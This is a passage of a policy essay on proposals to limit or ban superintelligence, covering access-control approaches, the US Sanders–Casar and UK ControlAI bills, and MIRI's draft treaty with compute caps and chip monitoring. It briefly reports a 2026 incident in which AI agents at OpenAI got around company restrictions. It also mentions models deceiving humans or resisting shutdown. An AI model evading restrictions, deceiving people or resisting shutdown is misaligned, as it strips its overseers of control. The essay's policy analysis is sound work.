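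Luuk describes an AI system's effect on the world with the formula IKC + KC + C, where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Control includes every action the system has the access and permission to take. If I is 1, K is 0.5 and C is 0.2, the formula gives 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.4. Halving the system's intelligence reduces the total only to 0.35, while halving its control reduces it to 0.2.

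Control matters most here because Luuk put it in every term. The formula expresses the argument clearly, but it is not evidence for it.

Luuk also ran a simulation in which artificial agents searched for useful discoveries. More intelligent agents were better at choosing which ideas to test, but each test took every agent the same time. In a digital setting with quick tests, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When Luuk added ten points at which the agents had to wait for authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. In a physical setting, where each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed about 95 times as long as in the digital setting.

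The waiting would have a similar effect in any race. If one agent needs 10 days and another needs 86, the first is 8.6 times faster. With a compulsory delay of 32 days for both, they would finish in 42 and 118 days, and the first would be only 2.8 times faster. Luuk says that the simulation illustrates the theory and does not model real AI systems. The simulation also leaves out discovery by reasoning alone, which is how AI has made its most impressive discoveries so far.

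Under this approach, companies would keep AI in an advisory role by default, give it as little access as possible and require several people to approve critical actions. Some approvals would need a physical key, so that software alone could not complete them. Developers would also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data and restrict what a model can look up, which fits the results in *Deep Ignorance*. A hospital or power company could adopt many of these measures now, without waiting for a treaty.

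Luuk gives two main reasons for limiting an AI's control and knowledge rather than its intelligence. If AI improves very fast, nobody will be able to reduce a running system's intelligence in time. If it improves slowly, there will be time for limits on control and knowledge to work. But Aguirre's training cap would apply before a system exists, so it would not depend on slowing down a running one. Luuk's stronger objection is that a developer elsewhere could build the more intelligent system anyway, which is why Aguirre wants an international agreement.

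The two proposals overlap more than Luuk's title suggests. A limit on autonomy is largely a limit on control, and Aguirre intends the compute caps as a backstop to the other rules. The proposals differ most on what happens if the other limits fail. Luuk accepts that AI could do damage very quickly in purely digital systems, where tests are fast and no physical key is needed. Companies also have a commercial reason to remove approval steps, because each one makes an agent slower and more annoying to use.

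## Bills to ban superintelligence

Aguirre described a prohibition but did not draft the legal text. In September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain presented bills that would make it a crime to develop superintelligence. The bills define superintelligence very differently. Depending on how courts read those definitions, the bans could cover only machines that nobody has built yet, or also models that millions of people already use.

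### From a public statement to legislation

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". This would be a moratorium, although headlines usually called it a ban. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, signed the statement, as have more than 100,000 other people.

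The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. That figure therefore includes people who don't want a permanent ban. In Britain, a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI in January 2025 found that 60% would outlaw the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. Neither "superhuman" nor "smarter-than-human" matches the legal definitions in the bills, and people who oppose a superhuman machine may feel differently about losing a chatbot they use every day. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most adults think AI is developing too fast, but that doesn't mean they want it to stop.

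Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, first tried to slow AI down by restricting its buildings. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, which they said would buy time for strong federal rules, according to Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Under the draft text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), construction and upgrades would stop until Congress passed laws to:

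- make the government review and approve AI products before release
- share the economic gains of AI with workers
- protect communities from higher electricity bills and environmental damage

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

A breach would be easy to find because a large building site is hard to hide. The bill's definition covers any site that develops or runs AI at scale, and any site with more than 20 megawatts of peak power that has either liquid cooling or very high-power server racks. It could therefore include a big weather-forecasting supercomputer that runs no AI. Existing data centres could still train new models, so the bill would limit how fast AI companies expand but not which models they develop.

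### What the Sanders–Casar bill would ban

Sanders's next bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, targets the models themselves. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. They gave their reasons in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all promised at some point to stop or pause development if they cannot keep it safe, and the sponsors want Congress to hold them to those promises. The sponsors also cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents at OpenAI got around the company's restrictions.

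The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system that meets either of these tests:

- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.
- It has enough capability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

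The first test would therefore ban AGI as well as superintelligence, even AGI without the autonomy that Aguirre's definition requires. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and an Associated Press story, Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), instead refer to AI that *exceeds* human cognition. Whether the test covers AI that only matches human cognition depends on which verb the final law uses.

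The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

A moratorium would halt development of advanced AI that is not superintelligent until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Licensing would then replace the moratorium. Companies would submit their plans before development and would need the department's final approval before public release. Advised by a board of outside experts, the department would monitor leading models, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

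The summary gives no deadline for the rules. A president could prolong the pause by understaffing the department, or shorten it by rushing out minimal rules.

### Whether today's models already qualify

On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman is right and the law uses the wording "match or exceed", the bill would ban Astra.

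A court would first have to decide which humans to compare the model with. Today's best models very probably beat the median skilled adult in a broad range of work, including programming, mathematics and medical questions. If "human performance" means that of the best specialist in each field, they exceed it only in some fields. The court would also have to decide what counts as "a broad range", since a model might beat people at 40 out of 50 office tasks and do badly at the other ten.

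The sponsors probably do not intend to abolish current products. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and said he hoped for medical breakthroughs. The bill's structure also suggests that "superintelligence" means something more capable than current systems, because if every leading model already qualified, there would be almost nothing left for the temporary pause on advanced AI to cover. But judges may follow the bill's plain wording over the sponsors' intentions, and an executive who faces 20 years in prison would want more certainty about which systems are banned.

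The list of precursors is a bigger problem because, without thresholds, a ban on the precursor abilities could cover more products than the ban on superintelligence. Any modern chatbot can deceive someone if a user tells it to play a role, and a coding agent can often edit the software that runs it.

The disempowerment test is much narrower, and today's models very likely do not meet it. Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so regulators would have to infer this from smaller experiments, such as simulated cyberattacks.

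### A British definition based on power

ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of a risk of human extinction from AI, wrote the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). The group had already helped Lord Hunt of Kings Heath bring a debate on an international moratorium to the House of Lords in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law.

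ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. This definition is based mostly on the harm a system could do rather than on how intelligent it is. MPs could end up debating a different version of the bill.

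Under this definition, a model that could solve every open problem in mathematics would be legal if it could not interfere with the state. A self-spreading program that did nothing but shut down police and army networks might count as superintelligence, because the draft defines an AI system as any system that adapts its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify.

Today's leading models probably fall short of this definition too, because none of them could take on an army. But "circumvent" is a weak word, and the definition doesn't require the system to act alone. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the speed and nature of a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Under the draft, a prosecutor could argue that a model which helps criminals break into a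 ministry can circumvent the government. The developer could answer that people carried out the attack and that the damage was not serious enough to threaten national security.

### Resources, skills and accelerants

A prosecutor who waited for proof that a system could overpower the police might be too late. Most of the draft therefore deals with three kinds of precursor:

- Resources are measurable inputs, starting with compute. The Home Secretary would designate important suppliers, such as large cloud companies, which would have to record who gets their computing power, how much they get and, if known, why. Every supplier would have to report suspected offences.
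- Skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft lists breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. An ability counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction.
- Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names one, automated AI research and development.

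Developers would have to take precautions against improving the dangerous skills, for example by filtering training data and not rewarding harmful behaviour during training. Filtering removes facts more easily than skills, so the draft also requires the regulations to address abilities that transfer between tasks.

### Automated research as a crime

Of the draft's provisions, the ban on automated research would probably affect AI companies first, because they already automate some of their research. The government's AI Security Institute wrote in a letter that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models" and that this appears to be speeding up development. The prime minister reads from the letter in a transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

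Under the draft, using AI in research would be a crime only if the AI acted with "material autonomy". This means that the AI determines or strongly influences the goals, designs or methods of the research, and that no person has specified or approved them before each material stage.

A laboratory in London where AI agents write the code and a researcher approves every experiment in advance would most likely be operating legally. If the researcher goes home and lets the agents choose and run 200 experiments overnight, each based on the last, the laboratory may be committing an offence. That depends on whether the whole night counts as one "material stage" or each experiment does.

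The wording might also cover programs that automatically search for a good neural network design, which researchers, including many students, have used for years. Read literally, the draft could make using them a crime punishable by up to life imprisonment, since nobody approves each design beforehand. A sensible prosecutor would not bring such a case, but a university's lawyers might still tell students to stop.

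The ban applies only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the UK. Organisational steps count as part of this work, so Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could not avoid the law just by using chips abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic could still do such work in San Francisco.

### The offence of recklessness

A developer could also break the law through recklessness, without trying to build superintelligence. Under the draft, people are reckless if their work carried a substantial risk of producing superintelligence or helping others produce it, and they either failed to consider that risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. The court would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved one of the listed skills.

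A British company might train a new customer service model that, in safety tests, breaks into 30 of 100 dummy networks without help, when the previous version managed ten. An expert would almost certainly call that a meaningful increase, so the court would presume a substantial risk. The prosecutor would still have to show that the company acted unreasonably. If the company had filtered out hacking material, as the regulations required, and stopped work when it saw the results, a jury would probably acquit. If it had ignored the results and trained the model further, a jury might well convict. Failing to take the required precautions would establish recklessness if the failure was connected to the risk and the company had no evidence to the contrary.

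The draft would make things more difficult for security firms, some of which train AI to break into networks so that they can find weaknesses before criminals do. Under the draft, deliberately improving that skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions are not a defence.

### Penalties and detection

| | Sanders–Casar bill | ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Up to 20 years in prison | Up to life in prison |
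| Companies | The "corporate death penalty" | A fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines |
| The AI system | Destruction under the new department's supervision | Forfeiture and destruction of weights, data, code and hardware |
| Detection | The department monitors leading models throughout their lives | Suppliers' records, inspections, self-reporting and whistleblowers |

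According to Common Dreams, the "corporate death penalty" means that a company would lose the right to do business. Most large developers could survive the British fine, which would be up to £1 billion for a company with £10 billion in turnover. Their directors would probably worry more about prison.

The British draft is more specific about how the authorities would find a breach. Training a leading model takes a lot of compute, so a few large suppliers could identify most of the customers able to do it. This would work less well for detecting automated research, since small experiments need far fewer chips. An inspector would have to read the laboratory's logs to find out whether a person or an agent chose the next experiment.

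### A lawsuit and an export order

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

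A judge would not need a general definition of superintelligence to order these five companies to stop. But private plaintiffs suing under California's unfair competition law generally must show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice. That is difficult when the main harm they fear is a future catastrophe. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, using export controls and without any new law. The models returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, even though a presidential order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

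This limited release but did not ban development. It could take effect quickly because customers use Anthropic's models over the internet rather than running their own copies, as they could with an open-weight model.

### The cost of stopping

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has long opposed precautionary bans on AI. Its report *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Castro and McLaughlin, 2019) argues that most innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should generally let new technology develop and deal with specific harms. By this argument, a ban on superintelligence would delay cures and economic growth to guard against dangers that may never appear.

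Supporters of the bills can accept ITIF's general rule and still argue for an exception, because they believe a loss of control over superintelligence would be neither modest nor reversible. Sobel told Parliament that AI promises vast benefits for science and medicine but superintelligence would not be a tool people could use, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Some AI company employees also think the risk is not worth taking. Fortune quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who supports the US bill and thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

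This reply works better for a ban on superintelligence than for a pause on all advanced AI, because a pause would also delay ordinary improvements, such as a model that makes fewer mistakes when it summarises medical records. The British draft has no general pause, but its rules on skills could have a similar effect, since almost any better general model is likely to improve at one of those skills.

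### One country stopping alone

President Donald Trump opposes a halt because he sees AI as a race with China. In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, Roll Call reported. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry also object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement.

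Trump also said that the United States leads China "by a lot". If so, the country could pause briefly and still be ahead. Under a permanent ban, however, any lead would eventually run out.

The sponsors want other countries to stop eventually too. The US bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad. Sanders's data-centre bill goes further and would forbid exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws, although this would put less pressure on countries that can make their own. The US Senate bill quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as favouring a pause or slowdown if others joined in. However, every company and country can offer such conditional support while waiting for another to stop first.

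The objection is stronger in Britain because few of the leading developers are based there. DeepMind could move its most advanced work to California, and Britain would lose jobs and tax revenue without delaying superintelligence. ControlAI presents the domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. The draft would require the government to seek one and to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, a former defence secretary argues that the country's sovereignty over AI depends on keeping humans in control. A British ban would protect that sovereignty only if other countries joined, because a superintelligent system built abroad could still reach Britain over the internet.

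### Vague offences and broad powers

The phrases "a broad range of domains" and "material stage" give developers little help in working out what the law forbids. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. Resistbot's online petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* cites this argument.

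Yampolskiy is right about regulation in general. Courts decide every day whether a driver was careless. But they can compare each case with thousands of earlier ones, which isn't possible for superintelligence because nobody has built it. Vagueness is also a more serious problem when the penalty is life in prison. A legislature could use a vague standard to decide when a company must stop and ask a regulator, and reserve prison for people who carry on after a clear order. The British draft already provides for such orders, but it also allows prosecution without one.

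Those orders raise another objection, that a ban would give governments too much power. Under the British draft, the Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice for any period. An emergency direction could stop a company's work for up to six months even if the company had broken no rule. The Home Secretary could renew the direction after giving Parliament a written statement of reasons. Inspectors could test a company's models without letting the company watch. The draft creates no special right of appeal, so a company would have to ask a court for judicial review.

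In the United States, a president who controlled approvals could favour friendly companies or punish critics. Supporters answer that the alternative also concentrates power, because a handful of companies would decide whether to build superintelligence. Sanders calls their leaders "Big Tech oligarchs". The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June suggests that the executive already has considerable power over AI companies, even without a statute written for the purpose. A good law could limit that power by setting public criteria and deadlines. It would also be worth copying the safeguard in ControlAI's draft that binds the Crown, so that the British state could not build what it forbids companies to build.

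Some safety advocates who share the sponsors' fears find the US bill too blunt. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserve credit but a "more measured approach" is necessary.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the premise of these bills. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, and about as much as electricity or the internet did. A company may invent a powerful model quickly, but other people have to turn it into products, test those products and change their own ways of working. Hospitals and power stations are especially slow to adopt new technology, for good reasons.

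Narayanan and Kapoor, like Luuk, would restrict an AI system's power to act rather than its intelligence, through access controls, monitoring and audits. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving cyber defences, than try to stop the spread of AI. A strict ban would require intrusive enforcement and leave very few people or organisations in control of powerful AI. If AI turned out to be a normal technology, the country would have accepted both drawbacks without any benefit.

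The British definition fits this view better than the American one because it concerns a system's power over the authorities rather than how its thinking compares with people's. But the draft's offences apply long before anyone has given a system such power, and Narayanan and Kapoor would consider that early application unnecessary.

The main disagreement is about where the danger arises. Slow adoption in hospitals does little to reassure people who fear what happens inside AI companies, because those companies can use a new model the day they finish training it. In the letter that Burnham read out, the AI Security Institute wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it stressed that this was highly uncertain. Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in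 the previous six months combined. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a model improved by other models still can't run a power station unless somebody connects it, and that more cyberattacks are a reason to spend money on defence. The British government is doing so, with another £500 million in its latest budget for testing leading models, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting public services.

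But if a system could break through those defences by itself, limits on access would no longer work. The evidence so far doesn't show that any model can do this against well-defended targets on a national scale. Supporters of a ban want to act before one can, while opponents want more evidence first.

### Prospects in Washington and London

Neither bill is likely to become law soon. As of September, the US bill was unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled Congress and Trump opposed strict rules. Sanders wanted Democrats to campaign on the issue and said that candidates had "got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

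Democrats then won both houses in November. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the publication Transformer, judged strong AI legislation much more likely as a result. But the new majorities take over in January 2027, when all unfinished bills lapse, so Sanders and Casar will have to introduce theirs again. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump could then veto a ban, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Many Democrats may prefer a bill that lets a regulator block dangerous models without banning superintelligence outright. The approval process is probably the part of the Sanders–Casar bill with the best chance, as it resembles proposals from less radical members of Congress.

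The American midterms do not help Sobel's bill in the UK. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, had asked Burnham to support the bill. Sobel has also mentioned a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians, but its members back binding rules on the most powerful AI, a broader aim than this ban. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was exploring narrower measures on national security instead.

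Without the government's support, a bill like Sobel's rarely gets enough parliamentary time. If MPs do not reach it on the day set for debate, a single MP can block it by objecting. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November and does not appear to have advanced since.

The government took some time to settle on its own policy. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers as still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. By the end of November, Prime Minister Burnham was warning that AI which improves itself without human direction would be a "dangerous tipping point". ControlAI gives a similar reason for banning automated research, but Burnham did not propose a ban. He wants other governments to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Under the compact, people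 would stay in control of AI, developers would disclose risks and incidents, independent experts would check their work, and AI would serve the public and stay out of the hands of criminals.

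## A draft international agreement to stop superintelligence

A ban in Britain or the United States would leave developers in other countries free to carry on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore drafted a worldwide treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction.

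The draft argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify stopping, because governments already guard against far smaller risks in the nuclear industry. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing to stop other countries, a developer in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

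### What the draft forbids and allows

The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would track chips, review training and propose changes to the rules. Other countries could join the coalition, but the council would decide which ones got a seat on the council.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Little depends on this definition, because the main limits are amounts of training compute:

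- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the training in advance and show its code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing at the site, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model unless the technical body grants an exception, for example for self-driving vehicles or medical technology.
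- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

The 10^24 cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming that a model is among the most capable, and a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Between 50 and 100 models were already above it in mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the cap low to leave a margin for error.

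People could keep using the models that already exist, and companies could keep developing specialised systems for work such as drug discovery.

Scher and colleagues concede that the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, that the United States would give up its lead, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections might leak secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers. These drawbacks could last for decades, because the treaty is a moratorium with no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only after researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

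Enforcement would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, a member could take "protective actions" against any country trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country had joined. These actions would include sabotaging its computers, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters first.

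### From parameters to chips and days

Engineers estimate a language model's training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (roughly, its weights) by the number of tokens in its training text, and then by six. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens:

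6 × 70 billion × 2.4 trillion ≈ 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP

This would just exceed the cap.

The time it takes depends on the chips. The draft's unit of computing power is the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume that chips use 8-bit numbers and achieve half their top speed, which is again 990 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one chip performs about 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day, so the company would need about 11,700 chip-days.

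| H100 chips | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registering clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Year 2 |

A less efficient company might take two or three times as long. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent, the whole job costs about $700,000, so the cap would constrain universities and small start-ups as well as the largest AI companies.

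The treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, and anyone who secretly used one would need two years to reach the cap.

### How better algorithms erode the cap

The two years would soon shrink, because better algorithms would weaken this cap just as they would Aguirre's. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need 27 times less after three years, or 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and 16 chips could train it in 27 days. After a little more than four years, it would need less than 10^22 FLOP, and nobody would have to report training it.

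The current rate is uncertain. If efficiency doubles each year, it grows by a factor of 8 in three years, and if it grows fivefold each year, by a factor of 125. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that some of the most important improvements have different effects at small and large scales, so small clusters may gain less than the average suggests. But AI companies now use AI in their own research, which may have sped up progress since 2024. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

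Governments could keep lowering the cap, but eventually it would apply to ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues do not want anyone to monitor. They therefore propose to restrict research as well. The technical body would ban some work and monitor the rest in these areas:

- better ways to train general-purpose models
- ways to spread training over many small sites
- better AI chips and better ways to make them

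The agreement would prohibit anyone from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on a specialised system, such as one for medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not also advance general AI abilities. This could be hard to judge, because a faster training method invented for a medical model may work just as well for a chatbot.

### Finding existing chips and following new ones

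The largest data centres are easy to find. A site with 100,000 H100s uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 chips. But a cluster of 100 chips uses no more power than a few dozen electric kettles and could fit in an ordinary office building.

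To find smaller clusters, governments would have to require owners to report them, check sales records, interview technicians and inspect suspicious buildings. Smuggling makes sales records incomplete. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. The treaty gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but Scher and colleagues' timetable allows two years for the smallest ones, which seems more realistic.

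New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory used with them. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and track them to a monitored data centre. Production would have to stop wherever inspectors could not do this.

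Taiwan complicates this, since China claims it and most countries do not recognise it as a state. The draft suggests copying an existing arrangement under which international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear treaty. China has a growing chip industry, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

### Telling training from use

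Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are used for, because a data centre can legally run an old chatbot for millions of customers but not train a new one on the same machines.

With present methods, chips have to exchange far more data to train a large model than to run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore connect the chips with slow cables, which would still allow finished models to run but make large-scale training impractical. They could also install cameras, measure power use, and repeat some of the operator's declared work to check the results. Slow cables would no longer prevent training if someone developed a method that needed less communication, which is one reason the draft restricts research on spreading training across many sites.

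Ideally, the chips would contain controls that let inspectors monitor them remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls secure enough to resist a government trying to cheat discreetly. Weaker controls might take months. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site, and any chips they could not check would have to be switched off.

Advances in AI since the draft appeared have made checking compliance harder. According to the draft, the models of August 2025 were probably not capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, but if models could do a large share of AI research, inspectors would have to monitor how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. Models now do some of this research at the leading companies. By that reasoning, a treaty that left today's models running with little supervision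 would probably no longer be enough.

### Checking researchers

Banned research is harder to detect than banned training because it needs little equipment. Scher (2026) cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that used fewer than eight H100 chips. The treaty would let anyone own 16 without monitoring. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test their ideas on bigger clusters, where inspectors could look for techniques that are not on the approved list.

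Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance. Paying informants is one of the most promising, because a secret project needs many people and any of them could report it. A similar American programme for financial crime gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also work full-time inside AI companies, as they do in every American nuclear power plant.

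Another method is to have AI systems review a company's code and alert a person only when they find something suspicious. This would protect trade secrets, but somebody would first have to make sure programmers could not trick the AI systems.

| Task | Available now | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Find existing chips | Sales records, satellite images, power data, inspections | Secure location tracking |
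| Follow new chips | Factory inspections, shipping records | Chips that stop working without a current licence |
| Tell training from use | On-site inspectors, cameras, switching chips off | Secure controls inside chips, reliable checks of declared work |
| Check researchers | Informants, interviews, intelligence, signed declarations | Automated code review, monitoring of what people ask AI systems to do |

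"Available" means only that governments or companies already use such methods for other purposes. No international agreement has yet used them to limit AI training.

Scher guesses that a ban would reduce the total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. He calls this estimate speculative, and it also assumes that people do the research. Users of an AI system that could do the research would not have to pay salaries or recruit researchers willing to break the law, and they could run as many copies of the system as their chips allowed.

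### What inspectors could see under earlier treaties

Nuclear agreements are the most encouraging precedent. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either usually takes large, specialised plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities and has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place. Even so, India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and built them despite sanctions.

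Chemical weapons are harder to monitor because many of the ingredients have ordinary industrial uses. Countries have declared 97 former production sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever used this power.

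The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A small laboratory can grow dangerous microbes with the equipment it uses for vaccines, so even a thorough inspection might prove little. Members meet every five years and exchange information voluntarily. The Soviet Union joined but ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the proposed text.

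AI chips are somewhat like enriched uranium, since few factories can make them and dangerous projects need a lot of them. AI research is more like biology research, because a small team can do it with ordinary equipment and for legitimate reasons. A trained model is harder to contain than uranium or a microbe, since anyone with the weights can copy them in minutes.

In 1963, the nuclear powers that signed the first test ban left out underground explosions because they were too hard to detect. Governments might similarly agree to limit chips and large-scale training but not research. Compliance would be much easier to check, but better algorithms would let developers build more capable systems without exceeding the limits.

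### A plan to delay superintelligence to 2040

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the non-profit AI Futures Project, proposes accepting some of that erosion and building more capable AI under joint supervision. It describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. The group of AI forecasters, led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, calls the proposal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare.

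Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, summarises the proposal, to which he contributed some of the writing. It has four main stages:

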